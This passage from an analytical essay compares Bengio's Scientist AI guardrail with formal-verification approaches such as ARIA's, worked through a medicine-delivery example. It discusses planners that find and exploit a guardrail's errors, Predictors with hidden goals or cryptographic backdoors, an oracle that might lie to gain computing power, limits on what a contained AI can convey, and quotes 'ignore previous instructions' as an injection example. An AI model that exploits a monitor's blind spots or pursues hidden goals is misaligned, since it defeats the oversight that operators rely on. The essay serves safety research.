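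## Trusting one AI system to certify another

A guardrail lets a hospital use a planning AI without trusting it, as long as the hospital can trust the guardrail. If the Predictor supplies both the model of demand and the estimate of harm, the hospital has to trust another neural network instead of the planner. Rob Wiblin gave a current example when he interviewed Bengio for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. As Wiblin understood it, Anthropic uses its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and he asked why a company that doesn't trust a model would trust it as a monitor.

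Formal proofs avoid this problem for the step from the world model to the plan, because a short program can check a proof from any source. But whether the world model is true depends on facts about patients rather than on logic, so no short program can check it.

Fornasiere and colleagues compare Scientist AI to a proof system, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. In Scientist AI, a generator proposes explanations and an estimator judges them, which is a good reason not to worry much about a misleading generator. But the estimator, the part that most needs checking, is a large neural network, so people can't check it as they can the simple verifier in a proof system.

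### How a certifier can fail

The Predictor can make an honest mistake. For example, it might underestimate a new disease because nothing in its data resembles it.

A mistake by the Predictor does more damage if the planner makes it too. Suppose some clinics stop reporting when their clerk is ill, and the ministry's software records each missing report as zero demand. A planner that learned from these records will send those clinics too little medicine, and a Predictor that learned from the same records may approve the plan. With contextualisation, the Predictor could learn that a missing report isn't a measurement of zero, but contextualisation can't recover the missing numbers.

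A planner can also find the cases that the Predictor gets wrong. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that queries on which the Predictor is wrongly confident become rare with more training. How rare they are depends on which queries people or programs submit. Suppose the Predictor is badly overconfident about one in 100,000 of the plans that pharmacists write. If a planner learns what those plans have in common, half of the plans it proposes could share those features. The argument for accuracy would then have to assume that the Predictor is reliable even on queries that a planner chose because they mislead it.

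In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio calls a fully adversarial contest "hopeless" for the guardrail, because neural networks always make some mistakes. He proposes having the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training the planner and the guardrail together as one network that answers two kinds of question. Training could then keep the planner away from plans for which the guardrail's estimate is unreliable. But a single network can't check its own plans independently. If it is wrongly confident that a flooded road is safe, it will both propose and approve a plan that uses the road. Joint training would therefore reduce the planner's exploitation of the guardrail's errors but increase the number of errors they share.

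Finally, the Predictor could mislead people because it has acquired a goal of its own. Tests might not reveal this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. LawZero's 2026 safety case is mainly about Predictors that mislead people, but it concerns goals that arise during training, not goals planted by a saboteur.

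### Training that ignores consequences

An AI oracle is a system that only answers questions. Bengio explains in the 80,000 Hours interview why rewarding one for accurate predictions is dangerous. An oracle that seeks accuracy over many years could lie today so that people give it more computing power. It could also make the world easier to predict by getting people to kill each other.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of a Predictor's answers. This rule applies to the training loss, the way training updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to release. Suppose two versions fit the hospital's records equally well, but version A's forecasts cause the shortages they predict. A developer who tried both in the field would find A more accurate and release it. Under the rule, the developer can use only the fixed dataset to choose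 between them.

The developer may add observations from the field to the dataset for a later Predictor, as ordinary records, but may not use deployment results to select later Predictors. A company might find that rule hard to obey, since it would naturally keep the designs its customers liked best.

The Predictor still has to learn what effects its answers would have. Training can include questions such as "if the system published a 10% risk, how likely would a shortage be?", with the published figure set from outside. The Predictor learns to answer these questions but gets no feedback about which figure would be best to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

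The 2026 paper also states the rule mathematically. Suppose a fair coin toss next month will decide whether the north road or the south road gets repairs. Suppose also that we swap the two outcomes in every possible future and in every question about them, but leave the past unchanged. The prior gives the swapped futures the same probabilities as before. Training is *consequence-invariant* if no such swap affects the training objective or the probabilities of the network's updates. A bonus for Predictors whose answers lead to repairs on the north road would break this rule, because the swap would turn it into a bonus for the south road. The exact posterior satisfies the corresponding condition because it depends only on the prior and the data.

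This condition doesn't rule out every goal. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. Because up and down are mirror images, a consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides. But it could steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also accept that consequence-invariant training is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour.

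Even if training never rewards a Predictor for steering events, it could produce one that does so by accident. The paper's main theorem is about how likely this is.

### Theorem 5.26 and its short proof

Training is random, because it starts from random weights and usually processes the data in a random order. The theorem limits the probability that this process produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded deployment would raise the log-odds of harm by more than A_safe according to the posterior. At every training step t,

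P(the Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors compare Predictors with about the same *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss is zero only if a Predictor matches the posterior exactly. The proof sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, as they are before training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band, an effect the paper calls *enrichment*.

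The table uses invented figures, with a C_bad of 50.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Highest dangerous share during training | Chance that the Predictor is in this band at step t |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 0.005% | 1% |
| Middle | 4 in a million | 0.02% | 9% |
| Low | 2 in a million | 0.01% | 90% |

Here R_shell is 4 in a million, so the bound is 50 times that, or 0.02%. To get the total chance of a dangerous Predictor, we average the third column using the last column as weights, which gives at most about 0.011%. The proof is essentially that an average can't be higher than its largest entry. As training reduces the loss, it moves Predictors from one band to another, but that only changes the weights. The proof also assumes that training never reaches Predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start.

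The proof is short because it assumes the enrichment condition, which limits how much training can multiply the dangerous share. The condition requires only that this limit, C_bad, be finite, but the bound is useful only if C_bad × R_shell is small. If training could multiply the dangerous share by 250,000 in this example, the bound would be 100%. Bengio and colleagues expect little enrichment because consequence-invariant training has no direct signal that favors dangerous Predictors, but they acknowledge that the training signals could still be correlated with danger by accident.

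### Are dangerous Predictors really that rare?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. The 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure in the mental-health chatbot example assumes 10,000 independent errors, an assumption the theorem does not make.

A neural network's errors may be far from independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. Suppose one randomly initialised Predictor in 10,000 treats agreement with the user as harmless in every context. That Predictor could misjudge all 10,000 turns for that one reason, so R_shell would be at least 1 in 10,000. The theorem would still be true, but the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would not be a useful estimate of the actual risk.

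An appendix to the paper replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each question. Suppose this space has a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them correspond to the safety judgements in the chatbot example. If the arrow points in a uniformly random direction, on average 1% of its squared length lies along those 10,000 dimensions. If a Predictor is dangerous only when this share reaches 10%, the appendix's formula gives a proportion of dangerous Predictors below 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰.

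Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of the enrichment to be at most roughly proportional to the number of harm-related dimensions. If it equaled that number in this example, training could multiply the share of dangerous Predictors by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁰⁰, and they would still be extremely rare.

However, the errors of Predictors with the same loss may not point in random directions. The loss penalises some errors heavily and others hardly at all, so large errors will tend to be of the kinds it penalises least. If these include errors about harm, they could make up 10% of a typical Predictor's squared error, and the formula would then give no protection. The paper acknowledges this possibility, and it requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight, which should increase the penalty for errors about harm.

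Training could also favour a harmful misreading because it is simple or explains a lot of text. If the share of Predictors that treat agreement as harmless rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 within a band, C_bad would have to be at least 1,000. This could happen without training breaking any rule about consequences.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio explains the guarantee by asking what evil can come from a randomly initialised network, and answers "Not much". This is reasonable for a system that can only do harm by acting, but a guard that doesn't work can let through another system's harmful actions.

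For example, an untrained network might answer close to 50% to every question. The 2026 paper treats this starting point as conservative because 50% is a high estimate of harm. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 1% would block everything, but the 2026 rule compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. When both estimates are about 50%, the increase is close to zero, so the guardrail approves nearly every plan. If operators used this rule to guard a dangerous planner, nearly all untrained Predictors would count as dangerous, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the theorem would give no useful bound.

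A developer could avoid this problem by considering only Predictors with low loss, and the appendix gives a separate bound for each band of loss. But a Predictor with low loss is competent even if it reached that loss by luck, so the incompetence of random networks is no longer reassuring. Bengio and colleagues recognise that dangerous Predictors have to be rare at each level of loss, not just among untrained networks in general. They offer the geometric argument as evidence that they are.

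Nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad for a real system. The paper suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove much less, because even 300 independent training runs without a dangerous Predictor would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance per run is below about 1%. Testers would also need to be able to recognise a dangerous Predictor. The paper also suggests checking whether gradients, or other quantities that training uses, predict which Predictors are dangerous. If they do, enrichment could be large.

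The first guardrails may not meet the theorem's conditions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says the mathematical guarantee requires training a network from scratch, which is expensive. LawZero also plans to adapt existing models, and he expects the adapted models to be more honest but to lack the guarantee. An existing language model may already have learned to imitate people's goals, so its starting weights don't have the innocence the argument relies on.

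### What the theorem leaves out

Even if both factors are tiny, the theorem covers only some of the ways in which certification can fail.

| Failure | Delivery example | Does the theorem limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal in the Predictor | The Predictor understates harm on many queries so that a dangerous plan can continue. | Yes, if C_bad × R_shell is small |
| An honest mistake | The Predictor underestimates the effect of one flood. | No |
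| A posterior that misses the hazard | Nothing in the data suggests that the depot can become overloaded. | No |
| Misuse | An official uses accurate forecasts to buy up scarce medicine. | No |
| Adversarial queries | A planner words its proposal in a way that causes a low estimate of harm. | No |
| An agent built on the Predictor | Software repeatedly queries the Predictor to find the action most likely to achieve a goal. | No |

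The third row matters most for the circularity. In the theorem, whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on the posterior. If the posterior assigns almost no probability to the depot being overloaded, a Predictor that ignores overloading can count as safe, no matter how many hospitals run out. The theorem therefore helps us trust that the Predictor reports the posterior, but not that the posterior describes the world accurately.

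Bengio and colleagues expect contextualisation to give some protection against adversarial queries. If a delivery request contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system treats them as a record of what somebody wrote, not as an instruction. Contextualisation doesn't protect against attacks on the software that performs it, or against a planner that describes its plan truthfully but has found a case that the Predictor misjudges.

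When LawZero announced the paper, it said the safety case rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". It also claimed that accuracy and safety don't trade off. This is plausible for hidden goals, because a Predictor that matches the posterior can't skew its forecasts to pursue one. It doesn't hold for misuse, since more accurate forecasts would also help the official who buys up medicine.

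### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network can contain information that its answers leave out. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) in 2021. Suppose a network learns from a hospital's stock register, and internally tracks the true stock because this helps it predict other records. When someone asks whether the hospital has run out, the network might report the true stock or predict what the clerk would write. As with harm and its record, accurate entries can't show which one the network has learned to do, and nobody has correct labels for the shortages that a clerk hides.

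Bengio and colleagues give a partial answer. Scientist AI expresses its hypotheses in the same language as recorded statements, so people can ask about a hypothesis directly. Its estimate of whether a recorded claim is true also affects its final answer and the training signal. If it offers a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion, its probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency.

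In his 2025 talk on the subject, Bengio accepts that this doesn't fully solve ELK. According to the summary of the talk, the system may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie. That might be good enough for a scientific assistant but not for a guardrail. Suppose part of the network has inferred from drivers' logs that the bridge is closed, but this inference never affects the network's answers. The Predictor might then give a 3% chance that the bridge is closed, and the guardrail would approve the delivery just as if the Predictor had lied.

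Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network could have internal beliefs that it can't express in language, and even a hidden process that steers safety judgements while giving coherent explanations. They argue that such a process would either show up in the explanations or require many coordinated errors, which Theorem 5.26 shows are unlikely. This part of their answer to ELK therefore depends on the same unmeasured factors as the theorem.

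### Independent critiques

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the 2024 harm bounds, argues that their main assumption, realizability, is circular. According to the note, checking that an open-ended system's theories include the true one would mean checking that its world model is adequate, and the guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

This objection is partly right. The assumption is weaker than having an adequate model, because a system can consider the true theory without anyone knowing which theory that is. A sufficiently broad collection of computer programs could plausibly contain the truth. But such a collection also contains the contrived disaster theories that can make the strong bound useless. To get a useful bound, someone has to narrow the collection, and then needs a reason to believe it still contains the truth.

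The note also argues that no theorem about training can prevent someone from building an agent around the Predictor. As evidence, it quotes what it presents as a concession that Scientist AI "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding". In the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, however, those words describe ordinary language models. The point still stands, because Bengio and colleagues say that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't. They would require explicit, audited rules for the surrounding software, which people would have to enforce.

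*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* (2025) argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI, and that the method for building it has practical and theoretical problems. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, one of these objections is that a system can't infer causes without acting.

Bengio addresses a similar worry in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, and an agent built on top of it could propose informative experiments for the guardrail to check. The records would help with familiar actions. But if a ministry has only issued warnings when demand was already rising, the Predictor may not be able to learn from its records what a warning would do at another time. Someone may have to run an experiment to find out, and the guardrail would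 need to assess the experiment's safety before anyone knows the result.

### Ways to break the circle

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues includes several checks that don't depend on the Predictor's honesty, although none of them covers everything.

Small proof checkers cover only the step from the world model to the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting what the proof-finding AI can learn and do. It could learn only from mathematics and computer science, and it could act only by adding proven facts to a library. It would then know little about the outside world and have few ways to influence it.

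People can check the assumptions in a world model if it is short enough to read, and auditing the model can be easier than auditing the AI that plans with it. In other safety-critical industries, regulators and the public can challenge the assumptions behind a developer's risk estimate, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI. A pharmacist could reject a rule that demand never exceeds ten doses a day, but would find it much harder to notice that a 200-page model leaves out strikes. The audit also helps only if the verifier uses the audited model instead of taking its numbers from the Predictor.

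Testers can compare a learned model with a published epidemic model, or withhold the records of a past outbreak from training and see how well the system predicts them. These tests can reveal honest errors and some dishonest ones. They work best on subjects scientists already understand, so they provide less evidence about a new disease or an unprecedented plan. A system with a hidden backdoor could also pass every such test.

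Separate teams could also build separate models, with a plan blocked if any model predicts too much harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the arithmetic for redundant components. If two components each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together only one time in 10,000. But if half of each model's failures come from the same faulty register, both models fail together at least one time in 200, which is 50 times as often.

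Separate builders therefore need separate evidence as well as separate code. One team could use hospital records and another pharmacy sales or physical stock counts. They would also need to think about the problem differently, since two teams that both forget about bridges will agree that the route is safe. Disagreement between the models would give people a specific question to investigate.

Operators can also check the model against events while the system runs, and switch to a backup if the model proves wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues add that approval could expire after a fixed period, so that the system has to pass verification again. These checks work well for errors that become visible before they do much harm. If a hospital uses 20 doses on the first day when the model allows at most ten, staff can see the error while there are still 40 doses in the cupboard. The checks help less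 if the model treats a weak bridge as sound, because the first sign of that error may be the bridge's collapse.

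## Where a combination could work: bounded technical systems and open-world questions

Whether the two proposals combine well depends on the domain, because some predictions are harder to test than others. Hospital staff can test an assumption about demand by counting doses, but nobody can test a forecast of public panic until the event that might cause it has happened. ARIA looked for applications in which engineers can write down most of the relevant facts, while the Predictor is meant to answer questions about anything, including how people will react.

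### The domains ARIA chose

The original thesis from ARIA lists what makes a domain suitable for an early demonstration. Scientists should broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it in detail, and small differences in starting conditions shouldn't make its behavior unpredictable. The remaining difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". The problem should also come in a range of sizes, from trivial to larger than anyone can handle today, and there should be an existing method to beat.

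Medicine deliveries fit this description quite well. Planning them is easy for one hospital and one truck but very hard for a whole country, even though trucks and cupboards are well understood. ARIA listed supply chains as a candidate area, along with electricity grids, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks.

ARIA also funded a team called SAILS to study pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library and mathematical models of their processes, and identified the most promising applications. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA gives no figures for costs, late deliveries or the strength of any guarantee. The work is evidence that people can model these processes formally, but not that a verified plan does better than an ordinary one. In a machine-learning strand it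 later cancelled, ARIA had aimed to test that in simulation by training a controller with proven risk limits to outperform uncertified ones. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications when it turned to cybersecurity.

The 2026 version of the thesis separates planning from science. ARIA expects that a planning tool could give recommendations with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. In epidemiology, climate science and macroeconomics, where causes are uncertain, ARIA suggests that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. An epidemic model can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the epidemic. Planning medicine deliveries involves both kinds of problem, because it takes arithmetic to track the stock and some epidemiology to predict demand.

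Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) similarly describes the approach as a good fit for grids and supply chains, and a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The table compares one case from each end of this range with the delivery example.

| Case | What the world model contains | What a Predictor could add | What a verifier could prove |
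|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | A processor's instructions and the behaviour of an operating system | The chance that real hardware, data or users differ from the model | The program never crashes on any input up to a set size. |
| Medicine deliveries | Stock, trucks, demand and delays | Probabilities of busy days, outbreaks and late trucks | The chance of running out is below a limit, if those probabilities are accurate to within stated margins. |
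| Advice to the public | Mostly what people believe and do | A forecast of how they will react | The message has certain properties, but very little follows about its effects. |

### Verified software

A program runs on a processor that follows a published list of instructions, so a world model for software can be small and nearly complete. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

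Developers already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project turned 239 of these tests into formal statements that the compiled program will exit normally on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the small core of the Rocq proof checker confirmed them. For comparison, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel by hand took 20 person-years.

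The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a length of about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. As Dalrymple and colleagues hoped, a short program can check what an opaque AI has found. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads a common type of data file.

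If the delivery system used libexpat to read hospitals' stock records, a proof of this kind could show that no malformed record would crash it, but not that a hospital actually has the 60 doses its record lists.

Even for software, the guarantee holds only within a model. Anthropic's model covers a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Many more real systems use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Both projects verify the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it.

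A Predictor would add little to these proofs, but it could estimate how often memory chips fail or which unverified library is most likely to contain a serious bug. It might also help people notice what a specification leaves out. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and specification. For example, a program that returns a blank page for every input never crashes, so it would satisfy Anthropic's specification but be useless. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

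The model stops being small once the specification covers effects on other systems. In a comment on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), one reader imagines trying to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. A Predictor could still estimate the probability of such an accident, but no proof checker could confirm the estimate.

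### Medicine deliveries with learned probabilities

Engineers can write an exact rule for a hospital's stock of doses: tomorrow's stock is today's minus the doses used plus any that arrive. The Predictor would supply the probabilities of demand and delays.

Suppose the hospital has 60 doses and expects a truck at the end of day five. It uses at most eight doses on a quiet day and, because staff are limited, at most 14 on a busy one. In the formal model, every quiet day uses eight doses and every busy day uses 14, so the model never overstates the stock. The hospital runs out if it needs more than 60 doses before the truck arrives. If the truck is on time, this happens when at least four of the five days are busy. If the truck is a day late, it happens when at least three of the six days are busy. The model treats any longer delay as a case where the hospital runs out.

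The verifier needs five probabilities. The figures below are invented, and the margins are in percentage points.

| Quantity | Predictor's estimate | Margin | Value the verifier uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an outbreak has begun | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| Chance of a busy day under ordinary demand | 10% | 2 | 12% |
| Chance of a busy day during an outbreak | 40% | 5 | 45% |
| Chance that the truck is one day late | 4.8% | 1 | 5.8% |
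| Chance that the truck is later than that | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.3% |

The Predictor gives separate figures for ordinary demand and an outbreak, since one average would hide runs of busy days.

More busy days and longer delays can only increase the risk, so the verifier takes the upper end of every margin. With ordinary demand, there is then a 0.09% chance of at least four busy days in five and a 2.6% chance of at least three in six. The truck is on time with a probability of 93.9%, so the risk is

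0.939 × 0.09% + 0.058 × 2.6% + 0.3% ≈ 0.54%

The same calculation for an outbreak gives 15.9%. Weighting the two by the chance of an outbreak gives 0.98 × 0.54% + 0.02 × 15.9%, or about 0.85%. Without margins, the risk would be 0.42%. The margins double that figure, but the plan still meets the 1% limit.

If the hospital then has a busy day, the odds of an outbreak rise about fourfold, raising the upper figure from 2% to about 7.5%. The same plan for a full cupboard would now have a risk of up to 1.7%, so the verifier would reject it and the planner would have to schedule the truck earlier.

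#### How the verifier can show its work

The verifier can write its result as a certificate that a short program can check. The certificate is a table with an upper limit on the risk for every situation the hospital could be in. Take the end of day four under ordinary demand, after three busy days and one quiet day. The hospital has ten doses left. If day five is busy, it runs out. If day five is quiet, two doses remain, and the hospital runs out only if the truck is late. The entry should therefore be at least

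0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 6.1% ≈ 17.4%

The checker tests whether every entry is at least as high as the weighted average of the entries that can follow it. If so, the first entry is a valid limit for the whole plan. ARIA wants its tools to handle certificates of this general kind, called reach-avoid supermartingales, including for systems so large that a neural network has to find the certificate.

#### How the margins enter the guarantee

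The 0.85% applies only if all five true probabilities lie within their margins and the rest of the model is right. The full guarantee is therefore

chance of running out ≤ R + δ + ε

R is the highest risk in the formal model for any values within the margins, here 0.85%. δ is the chance that at least one margin is wrong, and ε is the chance that a structural rule, such as the maximum of 14 doses a day, doesn't hold in reality. If δ is 0.1%, the total is 0.95%, which leaves only 0.05% for ε. If the margins have the common 95% confidence level, δ is 5% and the guaranteed bound is at least 5.85%, which is too high to be useful.

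ε also has to cover anything the engineers simplified. The example uses the same delays in an outbreak as at other times, which would be wrong if drivers fall ill too. The engineers could fix this by asking the Predictor for separate delay figures during an outbreak, but each new figure needs its own margin.

Bengio and colleagues don't derive margins for the Predictor, so they would have to come from records, which is feasible for common events. About 2,500 ordinary days would be enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that an observed rate of 10% reflects a true rate no higher than 12%. One hospital collects that many days of records in seven years, and several similar hospitals could collect them sooner by pooling their data.

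The rates of rare events are much harder to bound. Showing with the same confidence that an event observed in 0.2% of deliveries has a true rate below 0.3% requires more than 20,000 deliveries. A hospital that gets a truck every five days would need over 250 years to receive that many. Pooling a whole country's records would help, but one flood can delay a hundred trucks at once, so a hundred late deliveries may amount to a single piece of evidence. The small margin matters because an extra 0.1 percentage points on the chance of a long delay adds about as much risk as two extra points on the chance of a busy day.

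Unlike a forecaster, the engineers here can change the system. With a local reserve of 20 doses, a truck two days late would leave the hospital short only if at least five of the seven days were busy. Under ordinary demand, the chance of that is about 0.04%, even with the verifier's pessimistic figure for busy days. The guarantee would then depend much less on a probability that nobody can measure well.

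This division of labour has a clear advantage over asking the Predictor directly whether the hospital will run out. A direct answer is one number about a rare event, which is hard to test against the records. With the formal model, most of the Predictor's figures describe common events that people can count, and ordinary software calculates how likely the rare combinations are. The Predictor could also mislead the verifier, whether through deception or serious error, only through its five numbers.

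### Advice to the public

Now suppose the health ministry is deciding whether to warn the public that a medicine may run short. The stock model still applies, but the outcome depends mainly on how people react. Some will collect their medicine early, some will ration their doses, and some will pass on a garbled version of the warning.

Human behaviour is sometimes predictable in large groups. If each of 10,000 patients independently has a 5% chance of collecting early, about 500 will do so, and the chance that more than 600 will is below one in 100,000. Ammann makes an exception for cases like this, where individual differences average out. But the calculation fails if people copy each other. A single rumour could raise everyone's chance from 5% to 50% and lead thousands to collect early.

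One reader of Ammann's essay asks how anybody could build a model of human psychology that errs safely on the side of caution. A modeller could do so by allowing for any reaction, but the model would then allow for disaster with or without the warning. The difficulty is building a cautious model under which some actions can still be approved.

Dickson raises the same problem with chatbots and misinformation. A developer can't know whether a chatbot's reply will end up on social media, in a political speech or in a private email, so it isn't even clear whose mind to model. Writing the specification is no easier, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

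A Predictor could be quite useful here. It could draw on earlier warnings in other countries, point out a sentence that readers are likely to misunderstand, and estimate the effects of several versions of the warning. It might put the chance of serious harm at 6% with the warning and 9% without it. If that is the best information available, the ministry should probably issue the warning. But if only a dozen similar warnings are on record, they are too few to establish that the three-point difference is real, and there is no standard equation to make up for the missing data.

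A verifier could still prove that the dose in the message matches the official guideline, that a pharmacist approved the text before it went out, and that the ministry isn't telling two districts contradictory things about the same depot. These checks are useful, but a message could pass all of them and still cause a panic.

The ministry can get a stronger guarantee by limiting how many packs patients can collect in a panic. Suppose pharmacies share a register that lets each of the 10,000 patients collect one pack every 30 days. If the pharmacies hold 10,000 packs in total and can move them to where patients ask for them, no reaction to the warning can cause a shortage within 30 days. Proving this doesn't require a model of patients' psychology, only the assumption that pharmacists follow the register. The proof doesn't cover patients who halve their doses out of fear, so the ministry would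 still need the Predictor's forecast for that.

### The objection that the world is too complex to model

Dickson thinks even the delivery case promises too much. He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, not about the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to prove that bugs in the landing software wouldn't make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80%.

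More broadly, he claims that the most serious dangers from AI are too complex to model. He says we would have to simulate an entire human body over several years to predict precisely what a new virus will do. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state, and researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of one brain.

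Ammann replies that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For the virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. Cautious tests usually block some useful things too, and this one would block some gene therapies.

This shortcut is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it is also a claim about biology that could be false. Dickson points out that DNA can also cause harm if someone inserts it into a cell with a gene-editing tool, which a test of natural cell entry would miss. Zac Hatfield-Dodds adds in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown and that the proposed models of biology are far beyond current science. A supply-chain engineer has an easier task because people built the supply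 chain and can list its parts.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework paper, relies on that difference in his reply to Dickson. He says nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that verification is possible. The pharmacy register and the reserve of 20 doses are small examples. His reply also helps answer some theoretical objections. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. That result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out proofs for systems that engineers have deliberately kept simple.

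Omohundro also argues that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Another reader answers that engineers rarely derive what they need from those laws. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen an experiment couldn't predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. The dispute hardly matters for deliveries, because nobody will derive next month's demand from physics.

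Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework paper took shape, responded to Ammann with a different complaint. He says the approach's advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible, but about the dangers of powerful general AI when asked why it matters. He also says that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This second objection is unfair, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether its conditions still hold.

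The objection about feasibility and importance is harder to dismiss. Ammann answers that the approach keeps a dangerous AI contained and lets out only verified results. If a proof shows that just one delivery plan meets the specification, the AI can convey at most one bit of information, by giving the plan or declining to. If 1,000 plans would pass, its choice among them could convey about ten bits, which is still very little to manipulate anyone with. A page of advice to patients carries far more. So containment works well in the same domains as modelling, and a country relying on it could let a powerful AI schedule trucks but not talk to the public. Ammann accepts that each application would be narrow but expects many of them to add up to broad coverage, starting with critical infrastructure.

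Events since 2024 support parts of both positions. Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving, but thought major help against serious threats would come only with superintelligence. The October 2026 proofs show how much AI can already do once engineers have a model and a specification, but they don't show that AI can produce a sound model of demand, which Dickson considered the hardest part.

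Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, and concedes that people would also have to trust the hardware. In a supply chain, somebody would still have to check that drivers follow the approved schedule.

### What a learned posterior changes

A posterior deals with the objection about starting conditions fairly well, because a Predictor can spread its probability over the possibilities and so doesn't need a complete description of every patient in a district. The Predictor can also help fill in the model. Ammann suggests that AI systems could extract hypotheses from the scientific literature and reason over them by approximate Bayesian inference, naming Bengio's proposal as an example. She doesn't want to automate the modelling completely, though, since errors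 or deception by the AI could then enter the model unnoticed. Human experts would still write the model with AI help and audit the result.

The posterior doesn't turn an empirical claim into a proven one. Suppose biologists adopt Ammann's test for viruses, and the Predictor gives a 2% chance that a sequence which passes is dangerous for a reason other than cell entry. That estimate is useful because it tells them roughly how much risk the test misses. But they can't claim a total risk below 2%, however rigorous the proof about cell entry, and the 2% is itself an estimate with no proven margin of error.

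Dickson would mostly accept that. He says using formal models for rough estimates of failure rates would be much more reasonable than promising guarantees, though also less interesting. A combined system for deliveries would fall between the two. Its arithmetic would be proven, its probabilities for common events would have margins that people could check against records, and its figures for rare disruptions would be estimates.

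The Predictor could also help find gaps in a model that people consider complete. Before approving the delivery plan, an operator could ask it for the probability that the hospital runs out because of something the formal model leaves out, such as theft or a broken refrigerator. If the answer is 0.4%, adding it to the 0.95% puts the total over the 1% limit, and the engineers should extend the model or increase the reserve. An answer of 0.01% would be much weaker evidence, because the Predictor may have overlooked the same cause the engineers did.

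## What the two research programmes have done together, 2024 to 2026

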